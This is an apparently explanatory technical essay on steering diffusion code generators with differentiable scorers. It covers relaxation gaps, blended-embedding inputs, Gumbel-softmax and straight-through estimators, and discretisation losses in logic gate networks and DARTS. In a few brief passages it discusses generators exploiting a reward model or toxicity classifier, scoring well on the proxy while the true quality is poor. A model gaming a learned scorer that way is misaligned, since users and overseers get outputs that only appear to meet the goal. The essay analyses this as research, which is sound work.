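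Steering by the expected score would still require careful rounding. In the original example, the expected score of 0.495 is below the threshold of 0.8, so correction would continue. But the gradient would push position 1 toward `y` and position 2 toward `x` at equal rates until both reached an even split, where the expected score is 0.5 and the slope is zero. Setting one position to a single token makes the slope nonzero again, because the other position then has a definite token to match.

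### What the guarantee requires of a scorer

The same rounding works with some scores other than the expected score. In *Unsupervised Learning for Combinatorial Optimization with Principled Objective Relaxation*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed that rounding never raises a cost, which a method tries to minimise, if the cost is concave in each position separately. The equivalent condition for a score is convexity, which means that when only one position is blended, the blend never scores higher than the weighted average of its tokens' scores. The distance-based scorer doesn't meet this condition. With position 2 held at its original probabilities, `x` and `y` at position 1 score 0.45 and 0.55, but their blend scores 0.9, so choosing either token lowers the score.

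To test whether the condition matters in practice, Wang and colleagues searched for large groups of fully connected nodes using two objective functions that agree whenever every probability is 0 or 1. One was linear in each probability. The other passed each probability through a sine wave that oscillates between those endpoints. On graphs from Twitter, the groups averaged 92.6% of the best possible size with the linear function and 76.8% with the oscillating one. Some of this difference may arise because the oscillating function is harder to train on, rather than from rounding.

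Another of their experiments is closer to program scoring because the cost was learned. The task was to choose connections in a small grid so that every node touched at least one of them, at the lowest total cost. An unrestricted network predicted the cost of real solutions at least as accurately as a network restricted to be linear in each choice. But after the same rounding, the unrestricted network's solutions cost 61% more than the optimum, compared with 4% more for the restricted network's. In a related task where each node had to touch exactly one chosen connection, the gap was much smaller, with the unrestricted network at 3% and the restricted one at 1%.

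The true cost in both tasks is a simple sum, which suits a linear network. Wang and colleagues found that a similarly restricted network could be much less accurate at predicting the resources used by electronic circuits, where choices interact in complicated ways. Program correctness probably resembles the circuits more than the grid, so restricting a program scorer this way could shrink the relaxation gap while widening the proxy gap.

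The expected score avoids this trade-off because it is linear in each position, whatever scorer produces s(X). It also requires scores only for real programs, not blends. But computing it exactly can require scoring every possible program. For yes-or-no choices, mathematicians call the expected score the multilinear extension, and *Extending the Extension* (2024) notes that evaluating it for n choices can take as many as 2ⁿ calls to the original function. Twenty positions with two plausible tokens each give 1,048,576 programs. GradGuide's scorer takes roughly 50 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass, so one exact evaluation would take more than 14 hours.

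A short formula gives the expectation of the objective that Karalias and Loukas used for connected groups, because that objective depends only on pairs of nodes. No such formula exists for the expected score from a transformer that reads a whole program. Sampling can estimate it, but an average over 100 programs can have a standard error of 0.05, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.45 from 0.55.

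### Improvements that never reach the decoded program

Part of the relaxation gap remains even when averaging causes no error. Suppose that at each of ten positions, the better token has probability 0.40 and a worse one has 0.60. Each better token adds 0.1 to the score, whatever the tokens at the other positions, and each worse token adds nothing. This score is linear, so the soft score and the expected score are both 10 × 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.40. Argmax picks the worse token at every position, so the decoded score is 0.

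If the threshold is 0.45, steering has to raise the soft score by 0.05. The table compares ways of changing the probabilities, with their cost in KL divergence from the generator's proposal:

| Probability of the better token | KL divergence (nats) | Soft score | Decoded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.40 → 0.45 at all ten positions | 0.051 | 0.450 | 0 |
| 0.40 → 0.90 at one position | 0.551 | 0.450 | 0.10 |
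| 0.40 → 0.51 at one position | 0.025 | 0.411 | 0.10 |

Raising all ten probabilities slightly reaches the threshold with less than a tenth of the KL divergence of one large change, but no token becomes more likely than its rival, so the program stays the same. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so ten small shifts add up to much less divergence than one shift ten times as large. Reversing the order of the two distributions, as Cardei and colleagues do, gives almost the same divergence for the small shifts (0.051) and a higher one for the large shift (0.751).

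In the last row, moving one position just past the halfway point improves the decoded program and shifts the distribution only half as far as the ten small shifts do. But it raises the soft score by only 0.011, so most of the violation remains. With a penalty proportional to the violation, this option is never the best of the four at any λ. A low λ favours leaving the probabilities unchanged, and a high λ favours the ten small shifts.

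GradGuide's edit region limits this spreading because changes outside the region carry an extra penalty. A region with few uncertain tokens leaves less room for small shifts to add up. Within the region, the objective still doesn't specifically reward changing which token is most probable.

Cardei and colleagues used a measure that does depend on this when they required generated molecules to be absent from a database. They penalised each token by how far its probability fell below that of the most probable token. Their method searched strings in order of total penalty and took the first one that wasn't in the database. Applied to the variable names, the search would start with `x`, `y` at a penalty of 0, then try `x`, `x` or `y`, `y` at 0.10, either of which would compile. This search has no relaxation gap because every candidate is a discrete string. But it has to check each candidate separately,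 which is easier with a database lookup than with a 50-millisecond scorer or a full set of tests.

### How much of the gap reaches the finished program

A large relaxation gap midway through generation may do no harm, because the generator predicts the open positions again after each round of commitments. A mismatch in a draft affects the result only if the sampler commits the mismatched tokens or the draft influences another commitment.

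In the variable example, suppose the sampler commits only `x` at position 1. The generator then predicts position 2 again, conditioned on that declaration, and might now give `x` a probability of 0.95. If the sampler picks `x`, the function compiles, even though correction stopped too early at the previous step. If the sampler instead commits `x` and `y` in the same step, only remasking can repair the mismatch.

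The risk of mismatched tokens depends on how certain the tokens are and how many the sampler commits at once. If two top tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their joint probability is at least 0.98, however the two positions depend on each other. At 0.55 each, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.10. With eight tokens at 0.90 each, it is 0.20. Committing the most certain tokens first therefore avoids many mismatches, because it leaves uncertain choices until more of the program is in place. This protection weakens near the end, when the sampler has to fill whatever is left and no later prediction can account for the tokens committed in the last step.

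Kawamura and colleagues measured how quickly quality falls as a model commits more tokens per step. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, Dream 7B solved 70 problems at two tokens per step, 29 at four and 5 at eight. LLaDA-2.0 mini's score on grade-school mathematics fell less steeply, from 89.6% to 83.1% and then 49.8%. They used no scorer, so these figures measure the damage from committing tokens together rather than the effect of a misleading soft score. The results still suggest that a relaxation gap would matter much more at eight tokens per step than at GradGuide's rate of about two.

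Decoding even two tokens per step probably leaves some mismatches. Kawamura and colleagues replaced the plain mask at each open position with a blend of the mask's embedding and those of the most likely tokens, so that the prediction at each position could depend on the likely tokens at the others. Without retraining, this raised Dream's result from 70 problems to 83 at two tokens per step, and from 5 to 23 at eight.

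## Feeding the scorer inputs it never saw in training

Shao and colleagues labelled the training programs for GradGuide's scorer by running them, which is possible only with real tokens. During steering, the scorer receives averaged embeddings, which usually match no token in the vocabulary and are therefore out-of-distribution. Training corrects the scorer's mistakes on real programs but doesn't directly control its output at points between tokens.

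### How far a blend lies from real tokens

Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Interpolation* that the token embeddings of a 169-million-parameter diffusion model all have nearly the same length, whether the token is common or rare. The embeddings therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere. A straight-line average of two points on a sphere falls inside it, where there are no tokens.

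The displacement is larger when the blended tokens are less similar. Kawamura and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the three most likely tokens at open positions, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. On Python problems, it averaged 0.75 for Dream and 0.45 for LLaDA. An even blend of two embeddings with equal length and similarity c has √((1 + c)/2) times that length. At these averages, the blend would be about 6% shorter than either embedding and point 21 degrees away from both in Dream, compared with 15% and 32 degrees in LLaDA.

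The change of direction probably matters more than the loss of length, because these models rescale their internal vectors to a standard length before each layer. GradGuide's scorer probably rescales them too, since it belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, on which Dream is built.

Kawamura and colleagues also tested whether the position of a blend affects a model's output. The previous section's blends combine the likeliest tokens with the mask token, whose embedding is almost at a right angle to theirs. In one version, the blend lies on the straight line between the mask and the average of the candidates. In the other, it follows the arc between their directions and keeps the mask's length. Both versions average the candidates in the same way. Out of 164 HumanEval problems, Dream 7B solved:

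| Tokens per step | Plain mask | Straight-line blend | Blend along the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 76 | 83 |
| 4 | 29 | 39 | 53 |
| 8 | 5 | 14 | 23 |

The model was not trained on either kind of blend, yet even the straight-line version helped. An out-of-distribution input can therefore carry useful information, but how much the model can use depends on where the blend lies. Moving the blend more than 30% of the way from the mask toward the candidates reduced accuracy in all four models tested.

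Part of the benefit may come from better agreement between tokens. On prompts with two valid answers, such as "New York" or "San Diego", Kawamura and colleagues compared simultaneous token predictions with a reference that fills in one token at a time. Dream's KL divergence from the reference was 4.27 nats with plain masks, 4.11 with straight-line blends and 1.76 with blends along the arc.

Training on blends doesn't necessarily make a model rely on them. Nigam and colleagues let their model learn how much of its own predictions to mix into the mask. The share started at about 0.13 and fell to 0.056 when the blends followed an arc and to 0.030 when they followed a straight line.

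All these results concern generators that take their own blended embeddings as input. GradGuide's averages also leave out the mask embedding, so they avoid the mixture of perpendicular embeddings that caused the most distortion. However, early in generation, a position may spread its probability over dozens of unrelated tokens. The average can then be much further from any of their embeddings than a blend of two similar operators is from either operator.

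### Four ways to present an undecided token

In the loop condition from earlier sections, `<` has probability 0.55 and embedding (0.2, 0.9), while `<=` has probability 0.45 and embedding (0.3, 0.8). Steering methods can present this position to the scorer in at least four ways.

GradGuide's input is the **averaged embedding**, written e_soft from here on, which equals (0.245, 0.855) in this example. The gradient is the exact slope of the soft score, but the soft score may not mean anything at that point.

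**Gumbel-softmax sample.** This method adds random noise to the log-probabilities and then sharpens the result. The new weight of token v is

g(v) = exp((ln x(v) + ξ(v)) / T) / Σ exp((ln x(u) + ξ(u)) / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Each ξ is a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution, which one can produce by drawing r evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln r). With this kind of noise, the token with the largest value of ln x(v) + ξ(v) is an exact random draw from the original distribution. The scorer receives Σ g(v) · E(v).

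The temperature T sets how close this blend comes to a single token. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for `<` and 0.9 for `<=`. The totals are then −0.40 and 0.10, so `<=` leads by 0.50. The slope in the table is the change in the weight of `<=` per unit of change in that lead:

| Temperature | Weight of `<=` | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.99995 | 0.001 |

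Lowering the temperature T brings the scorer's input very close to a real token but makes the gradients more erratic. At a low temperature, the gradient is almost zero, but if the noise produces an exact tie, the slope is 1/(4T), which is 5 at T = 0.05.

**Hard token with a straight-through gradient.** The straight-through estimator gives the scorer a real token but calculates the gradient as if the input had been the average. The formula is

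e = e_soft + sg(e_hard − e_soft),

where e_hard is the embedding of a sampled token. The stop-gradient function sg returns its input unchanged but counts as a constant when the computer takes derivatives. The two copies of e_soft cancel in the value, so the scorer reads exactly e_hard. Only the first copy has a derivative, so the gradient still reaches the probabilities.

The scorer now scores a real token, but the slope describes only tiny movements around that token, while decoding jumps from one token to another. Let t be the fraction of the way from `<` to `<=`, and suppose the scorer's output is 0.2 − 0.4t + 1.2t². It scores `<` at 0.2 and the correct operator, `<=`, at 1.0. If the sample is `<`, the slope there is −0.4, so the gradient pushes probability away from `<=`. At the averaged embedding, where t is 0.45, the slope is 0.68, so the gradient pushes probability towards `<=`.

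Averaging the straight-through slopes over many samples also gives 0.68, because 0.55 × (−0.4) + 0.45 × 2.0 = 0.68. The match is exact only because this score is quadratic. It would also disappear under GradGuide's threshold, because with τ at 0.9 a sample of `<=` already passes and contributes no gradient, leaving only the misleading slope at `<`.

**Entropy-weighted mixture.** Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, proposed a compromise called EntRGi. Its input is

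e = e_soft + sg(w · (e_hard − e_soft)), with w = H(x) / ln K,

where H is the entropy of the token distribution and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The scorer reads (1 − w) · e_soft + w · e_hard. A position where the generator is confident gets mostly the average, which is then close to a real token anyway. A position where the generator is very uncertain gets mostly the sampled token.

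### Why one error grows as the other shrinks

Tejaswi and colleagues define two errors. The vocabulary error is the distance from the scorer's input to the nearest real token, and they expect it to make the score unreliable. The approximation error is the distance from the input to the averaged embedding, and they expect it to make the gradient inaccurate.

In the loop condition, the averaged embedding lies 0.064 from `<`. If the sample is `<`, the input moves in a straight line from the average to the token as w rises from 0 to 1. The vocabulary error falls and the approximation error rises, but their sum stays at 0.064. At w = 0.5, both are 0.032.

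A sample of the less likely token gives a less tidy result. The maximum entropy in these experiments is about 11 nats, and the operator's entropy is 0.69, so w is only 0.06. If the sample is `<=`, the inputs are:

| Input | Embedding | Vocabulary error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | (0.245, 0.855) | 0.064 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, T = 0.1 | (0.299, 0.801) | 0.001 | 0.077 |
| Straight-through | (0.300, 0.800) | 0 | 0.078 |
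| EntRGi | (0.248, 0.852) | 0.069 | 0.005 |

For Gumbel-softmax, the gradient follows the same blend that the scorer reads, so the last column doesn't measure a gradient error. EntRGi's mixture has a larger vocabulary error than the plain average because moving toward `<=` first takes it away from `<`, the nearest token. This is consistent with the derivation by Tejaswi and colleagues, which gives only an upper limit on the vocabulary error, but it means EntRGi can do worse than averaging on both measures at once.

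The small weight also limits how much EntRGi can help with near-ties. The weight w is about 0.06 for two equally likely tokens and only 0.42 for a hundred. In the previous section's variable-name example, both positions are split 0.55 to 0.45. If EntRGi samples the most likely name at each position, the soft score falls only from 0.90 to 0.84. This is still above the threshold of 0.8, so correction would stop even though the decoded function fails to compile. A hard token at each position would have given the correct score of 0.

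The argument for EntRGi also rests on an explicit assumption that the scorer's output differs more from its output on the nearest token as the vocabulary error grows. This is plausible, but Tejaswi and colleagues support it only indirectly, by noting that averaged embeddings steer usefully but less well. They don't measure how the scorer's error changes with distance. A small vocabulary error also doesn't guarantee a sensible input. An average of two tokens could land beside a third to which the generator assigns almost no probability, and the scorer would then score a program that the generator was very unlikely to produce.

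### What happened on chat prompts

Tejaswi and colleagues compared the inputs by steering Dream 7B and LLaDA 8B toward replies that a reward model rates highly. They used Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and took prompts from RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, which test chatbot abilities such as factuality and instruction following. For each collection, they ran 320 prompts with five random seeds and generated four replies per prompt, each up to 128 tokens. They made three gradient updates at every step, and the number of updates also affects the results.

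The reward model scored the finished text, so the reported rewards are decoded scores. To detect replies that merely exploit the reward model, a separate 72-billion-parameter judge, LMUnit, rated the text from 1 to 5 on questions about relevance, correctness, clarity, completeness and safety. The following results are averages over the three prompt collections for Dream with the 1.7-billion-parameter reward model:

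| Generator temperature and input | Best reward of four | Mean reward | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, no steering | 1.08 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 0.1, averaged | 2.07 | 1.38 | 3.94 |
| 0.1, straight-through | 3.11 | 1.25 | 4.03 |
| 0.1, EntRGi | 3.23 | 1.42 | 4.07 |
| 0.7, no steering | 3.25 | 1.17 | 4.03 |
| 0.7, averaged | 3.90 | 1.88 | 4.07 |
| 0.7, straight-through | 3.53 | 1.28 | 4.05 |
| 0.7, EntRGi | 4.02 | 1.88 | 4.09 |

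At temperature 0.1, where the generator nearly always picks its most probable token, the results seem to give mixed support to the warning about out-of-distribution inputs. Straight-through beats averaging by a full point on the best reply of four, but averaging has the higher mean reward on each of the three collections. This is probably because straight-through steering samples new tokens at every update, so its four replies vary more and it gains more from picking the best one. That variety is a weaker explanation for the judge's preference for straight-through at this temperature, unless the judge's scores cover only the best replies, which the paper leaves unclear.

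At temperature 0.7, ordinary sampling provides the variety, and averaging beats straight-through on all three measures and matches EntRGi's mean reward. The pattern holds with the other reward models. Across three model sizes and three prompt collections, the judge rated averaging higher than straight-through in six of the nine combinations and equal to it in the other three. On average, EntRGi scored about 0.02 higher than averaging on the judge's scale, which is no larger than the typical standard error of a single result.

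Reversing EntRGi's weighting, so that confident positions get mostly hard tokens, reduced its mean reward on RewardBench 2 from 2.20 to 1.79, close to the 1.80 for straight-through steering. The similar scores would make sense if most positions have low entropy, because the reversed rule would then treat nearly all of them as straight-through does. In this experiment, the gradient error from using hard tokens everywhere apparently did more harm than the unfamiliar inputs.

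LLaDA gave similar results for reward at temperature 0.7, although its tests had no outside judge. EntRGi had the best reply of four in all six combinations of reward model and prompt collection, and averaging beat straight-through in five. These inputs were even stranger than usual, because LLaDA shares only about half its vocabulary with the reward models. Tejaswi and colleagues gave each missing token an all-zero embedding, which pulls the average toward the origin. Dream shares its vocabulary with the Qwen models, so GradGuide's Dream generators probably don't have this problem.

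The experiment covers chat, where many wordings of a reply can earn similar rewards. In code, replacing `<=` with `<` can make a correct program fail. A scorer that is accurate on real programs must therefore change its output sharply between two similar embeddings, and its training doesn't determine where on the line between them the change occurs. Averaging could be riskier for code than these results suggest, but neither Tejaswi and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues compared the four inputs on programs.

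### Steering with a blend, checking the decoded text

Constrained Discrete Diffusion, the method that Cardei and colleagues used for molecules, looks for the soft sequence y that is closest to the generator's proposal x, as measured by D(x ‖ y), and whose argmax satisfies the constraint. It works toward this goal through Gumbel-softmax:

1. It starts with y equal to x.
2. It turns y into a Gumbel-softmax blend and measures how far the blend exceeds the allowed limit, such as a maximum toxicity. It then takes several gradient steps to reduce this violation and D(x ‖ y) together, with the same linear and squared penalties as GradGuide.
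3. It decodes y by argmax and measures the violation again. It then raises λ by GradGuide's rule, using this decoded violation, and increases μ up to a fixed maximum.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the decoded sequence meets the limit, for at most 1,000 rounds.

Unlike GradGuide, Constrained Discrete Diffusion checks the corrected sequence instead of the original proposal, and keeps correcting it before generation continues.

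The random noise may also help with a weakness of GradGuide, which stops correcting once the soft program passes, even if the decoded one fails. In the variable-name example, a low-temperature Gumbel-softmax blend is close to a real pair of names, and about half the draws are mismatched. If the method draws new noise for each update, a violation will produce a gradient in some updates. How often this happens depends on the temperature, which Cardei and colleagues don't report.

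They also prove that the distance to the set of allowed sequences shrinks at each step, up to a small error. The proof requires every point just outside the set to have a single nearest point inside it. The variable names break this condition because, from a split of 0.55 and 0.45, making both names `x` requires exactly as much change as making both `y`. The theorem therefore doesn't cover constraints that require two tokens to agree, and the evidence for those has to come from experiments.

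### Who counted the violations

In one experiment, Cardei and colleagues had a 110-million-parameter model continue 1,000 toxic prompts. The scorer was GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model they had trained to recognise toxic comments. Without steering, 32.1% of the continuations exceeded a toxicity limit of 0.25. With steering, none did, and in separate runs none exceeded the looser limits of 0.50 and 0.75.

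The same scorer apparently produced both the gradients and the violation counts. Cardei and colleagues say that a surrogate model determines whether the text meets the limit, and they name no other toxicity model for this purpose. The count of zero violations therefore shows that the decoded text's score met the limit every time, so no harmful relaxation gap remained. It does not measure the proxy gap, because toxic text that the classifier scored as acceptable would count as a success. The comparison with other steering methods is also uneven. PPLM, which reduced GPT-2's violations from 33.2% to 16.1%, used a different classifier, so it could not optimise against the one used for grading.

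The molecule experiment is stronger evidence because a separate program, RDKit, computed the final ratings of how hard each molecule was to make. At the strictest limit, 89.4% of the base model's valid molecules were too hard to make, compared with none under steering. Steering at that limit also reduced the number of valid molecules from 895 to 353, though at the loosest limit the number rose slightly to 938. The imitation scorer was evidently accurate enough here to keep every valid molecule within the limit. Its task was easier than a program scorer's, because it imitated a fixed calculation on short strings with a 40-symbol vocabulary.

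Constrained Discrete Diffusion also had no violations on three tasks with exact checks: generating molecules absent from a database, counting letters in a word, and placing a given word at a given position. These results don't test steering with a scorer. For letter counting, for example, ordinary software computes the answer, and the method then makes that number the most probable token.

Repeating the correction until the decoded text passes can take a long time. At the strictest toxicity limit, average generation time rose from 4.6 to 401 seconds. Three quarters of the samples took less than 12 seconds, so the rest must have averaged about 26 minutes. The text also became less fluent, with average perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the wording is under another language model, rising from 46.7 to 61.6. Cardei and colleagues tried 36 combinations of step size, starting penalty and number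 of inner steps on 200 samples. Every combination had a zero violation rate, but average perplexity ranged from 54 to 126, so text quality varied widely even when all the samples met the toxicity limit.

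## How much is lost when other relaxed programs and circuits are made discrete

The steering experiments described so far report scores for decoded outputs but not the soft scores before decoding, so they don't show how large the relaxation gap was. Researchers have measured the equivalent loss in other systems that train on blends of options and keep one option per choice at the end. The loss ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to nearly all of a system's accuracy.

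### From a fraction of a point to almost everything

A logic gate network classifies images using only operations such as AND and OR, which makes it very fast to run. Each gate takes two values from the previous layer and can apply any of 16 operations to them. During training, the gate outputs the weighted average of all 16 results. Afterwards, argmax keeps only the operation with the largest weight. Suppose a gate has a weight of 0.6 on AND and 0.4 on OR. If it receives 1 and 0, its output falls from 0.4 to 0 after argmax, but if it receives 1 and 1, its output stays at 1.

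Differentiable architecture search, or DARTS, applies the same idea to designing neural networks. At each connection, it blends candidate operations, such as a convolution and a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. It then keeps only the strongest operation at each connection and the two strongest inputs to each node.

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the loss for six-layer logic gate networks, and *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* (2020) measured it for DARTS:

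| System | Images | Soft accuracy | Discrete accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | MNIST digits, test set | 98.33% | 98.16% |
| Logic gates | CIFAR-10 photographs, test set | 52.04% | 50.72% |
| Logic gates | CIFAR-100 photographs, training set | 83.44% | 80.39% |
| DARTS | CIFAR-10 photographs, validation set | 87.87% | 10.34% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the discrete DARTS network did about as well as guessing. DARTS normally retrains the discrete network, which recovers much of the accuracy. A decoded program has no internal weights to retrain, and neither do logic gates, so in this respect logic gates are a closer comparison than DARTS.

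The loss can also fail to show up on training data. The CIFAR-10 logic gate network classified every training image correctly before and after argmax, and lost accuracy only on new images.

### Undecided choices

The weights in DARTS often end up nearly tied. *Fair DARTS* (2019) gives an example with seven candidate operations, the top three weighted 0.176, 0.174 and 0.170. Keeping only the top one discards 82% of the blend. The other layers were trained with that blend, so each now receives unfamiliar input and passes its own errors on. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* reduced the drop in accuracy by adding an entropy penalty, which pushes the weights toward 0 or 1 while the network can still adapt.

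Later work questioned whether the operation with the largest weight is the best one. *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (2025) reports that the blended network tends to rely too heavily on skip connections. It also describes a variant called DARTS-PT, which chooses operations by their measured influence on the network instead of by their weights. For code, the equivalent would be to choose each token by its effect on the expected score, as in the rounding method described earlier.

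Undecided choices can also be harmless. In a 12-layer logic gate network, Yousefi and colleagues found that 49.81% of the gates were still about as undecided after training as randomly initialised ones. Yet logic gate networks lose far less accuracy when made discrete than DARTS did, perhaps because many of those gates barely affect the output.

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, fixed one gate at a time to its most probable operation and measured how the network's error changed. The change correlated weakly with the gate's entropy, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and architecture.

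The same is probably true of code. A generator may give similar probabilities to `i++` and `++i` as a standalone statement, where either works, or to `<` and `<=` where only one is correct. Entropy can't be used to distinguish these cases, which is a problem for GradGuide's remasking because it sometimes relies on uncertainty alone.

### Many choices at once

Near-certainty about every choice doesn't guarantee a small loss either. Gerlach proves this with a network that adds up the outputs of many gates. Suppose there are 1,000 gates, the correct total is 10, and each gate puts weight 0.99 on "always 0" and 0.01 on "always 1". The blended outputs add up to 10, so the soft network is perfect. Argmax sets every gate to "always 0", and the total becomes 0. Setting any ten gates to "always 1" and the rest to "always 0" would give the correct total, but argmax doesn't do this. With 10,000 gates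 at 0.999, each choice is more certain and the error is just as large.

Gerlach's construction needs a score to which many choices each add a little. Programs also contain many choices, but their correctness often depends on a few tokens. The construction proves that confidence can be misleading but doesn't predict how often it will be.

The way choices interact is a closer parallel to decoding a program. Yousefi and colleagues found that the gap in ordinary logic gate networks grew as they increased the depth from 6 to 12 layers. An early error has more layers to pass through in a deeper network, much as a wrong declaration in a program can break every later line that uses the variable.

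### Sharp curvature

Curvature measures how quickly a slope changes. If training has reached a point where the slope is zero, moving a distance d changes the error by about

½ · h · d²,

where h is the curvature in that direction. With h = 2, a move of 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the error, while a move of 0.45 adds 0.20. Argmax therefore does most damage when the curvature is high and the choices are far from settled. *MS-DARTS* (2021) credits Zela and colleagues with finding that the instability of DARTS is closely related to its largest curvature, and with a rule that stops the search before this curvature grows too large.

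Yousefi and colleagues reduced the gap in logic gate networks by 98% with two changes to training. They added Gumbel noise to the choice of gate, and they used a straight-through estimator, so the network always computed with real gates. They argue that noise at temperature T has roughly the effect of adding

π² / (12T²) · (sum of the curvatures)

to the training error, which would favour flat regions. However, this approximation leaves out terms of order 1/T³, so it is reliable only at high temperatures, while they also use it to explain results at temperatures of 0.1 and below. In a separate test, using real gates reduced the gap further than noise alone did. Some of the improvement therefore comes from practising with discrete choices, whatever happens to the curvature.

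Curvature also limits how well a gradient can predict the effect of a discrete change. Gerlach used the gradient to predict how fixing a gate to a given operation would change the error. For the operation that argmax would choose, the predictions correlated well with the measured changes, at 0.58 to 0.99 across layers. But for the operation with the best prediction, the correlation was negative in all four convolutional layers of one network, so the changes predicted to help most tended to do more harm. The median squared change in a gate's output was about 0.000003 for the argmax choices and 0.42 for the operations with the best predictions, which is too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect reliably.

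The same limit applies to replacing one token with another. GradGuide avoids this error along the way by taking small steps and recalculating the slope, but it doesn't avoid it at the final argmax. An accurate program scorer seems likely to have high curvature, though Shao and colleagues don't measure it.

### Committing too late or too early

If argmax is applied only after training, the network cannot adapt to the discrete gates. Gerlach compared this with fixing all the gates at once partway through training and then continuing to train. Fixing them earlier raised the final discrete accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.63% to 66.41% in one small network and from 59.29% to 60.50% in another. A more elaborate method, which used gradients to decide when to fix each gate, did about as well, at 66.25% and 60.76%.

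Making layers discrete too early can also reduce accuracy. In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) made layers discrete one at a time during training, starting from the input. The gap between the relaxed and discrete networks shrank as they fixed more layers, but fixing all of them didn't give the best final accuracy, probably because it left the network too little freedom to learn.

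A small gap does not guarantee high final accuracy. When Yousefi and colleagues varied the temperature of their noise, the gap stayed small, but final accuracy was 57.5% at a temperature of 1 and 48.0% at 2. *PEML* (2026) describes an architecture search for trainable prompts, which are vectors that a language model receives along with its input. In that search, ordinary softmax followed by argmax lost 0.7 points, while Gumbel-softmax lost 0.6 but had lower final accuracy. These losses are tiny compared with the collapse of the original DARTS network, although the tasks and search spaces differ too much for a direct comparison.

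Current methods often combine gradual cooling with retraining. *DASH* (2026), which chooses an attention mechanism for each layer of a language model, lowers the temperature during the search, applies argmax, and then trains the resulting model to imitate a teacher.

A masked diffusion sampler commits to tokens gradually, which only loosely resembles fixing the gates of a logic gate network in stages. Training adjusts the unfixed part of the network to reduce task error, while the generator fills in tokens that are likely given its training, with some correction from the scorer. If the sampler commits to a wrong token, the generator may build a consistent but wrong program around it.

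### When gradient descent stops between programs

In *TerpreT*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) relaxed actual programs. Each unknown part, such as an instruction or the register it reads, had a distribution over its options. A soft interpreter ran the program on these distributions, treating the inputs to each operation as independent, and gradient descent raised the probability of the required outputs. They counted how many random starting points led to a discrete program that fitted all the examples, but did not compare accuracy before and after argmax.

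One of their tests used a ring of yes-or-no variables in which one was fixed at 0 and every neighbouring pair had to match. The only solution is to set them all to 0. The task is similar to making every use of a variable in a function have the same name. The success rate of plain gradient descent fell quickly with the length of the ring:

| Variables in the ring | Runs that found the solution |
|---|---|
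| 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 53% |
| 16 | 14% |
| 32 or more | 0% |

The failures occur where a run of 0s meets a run of 1s. The two runs pull the variable between them equally towards 0 and 1, so it settles at 0.5, where the slope is zero. Rounding it either way leaves a mismatched pair. Extra noise and careful tuning helped with rings of up to 64 variables, but no setting worked for rings of 128.

This failure is visible before decoding because the undecided variable matches each neighbour with a probability of only 0.5, so the soft program scores poorly. In the earlier example with two variable names, averaged embeddings gave a mismatched program a soft score of 0.9, whereas TerpreT's interpreter, which combines the probabilities of real values, would have given it 0.495.

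Gaunt and colleagues found that gradient descent solved six of 12 small programming tasks, with up to 2,400 tuned runs per task. Sketch, a program that searches for discrete values satisfying a set of constraints, solved all 12. It took 3.5 seconds to build a circuit that adds three bits, a task on which all 2,400 gradient descent runs failed. Spare parts made the search easier. For a simple NAND circuit, one extra gate and one extra wire raised the success rate from 36% to 60%, because more arrangements were then correct.

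Steered code generation should suffer less from this problem because it starts from a trained generator's predictions instead of random ones, and because most functions can be written correctly in many ways. But distant tokens must still agree, and the distribution could still settle between two consistent versions of the program.

### Running the soft program instead

A system can avoid this loss by never making the program discrete. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, built a model that learns its own programming language. One network proposes a soft program from input-output examples, and a second executes it one position at a time. Gradient search then adjusts the soft program until its outputs match the examples.

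In one task, the model learned to shift lists to the left by one to five places. One token came to represent a shift of one place and another a shift of two. For a shift of eight, which was not in the training data, gradient search combined four one-place tokens with two two-place tokens. The search raised accuracy on such longer shifts from 0% to 99%, and on new combinations of two known operations from 17% to 91%.

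Macfarlane and colleagues could have sampled a discrete program after the search, but they ran the soft one so that the final execution would match what the search had optimised. This removes the relaxation gap by definition. They don't report accuracy with a discrete program, so it is unclear how much would have been lost by using one. Training still has to push the model toward discrete choices. Without Gumbel noise in the executing network, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 97% to 5%, and lowering the temperature too quickly also severely hurt performance.

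This option isn't available with a C++ compiler, because a condition that is 55% `<` and 45% `<=` has no meaning in C++. The executing network can process such a blend only because it trained on blends. Running both versions and taking the weighted average of their outputs wouldn't help. For the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 5, the version with `<` returns 10 and the version with `<=` returns the correct answer, 15, so the average is 12.25, which fails the test.

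## What reward-model over-optimisation results predict

The proxy gap would remain even if the relaxation gap were closed, because a scorer can also misscore a discrete program. Most research on such errors concerns chatbots. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, then push the chatbot toward replies with high predicted scores. Reward models normally read finished text, so these experiments have no relaxation gap, and any difference between predicted and true quality comes from the proxy.

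### The gold-model experiment

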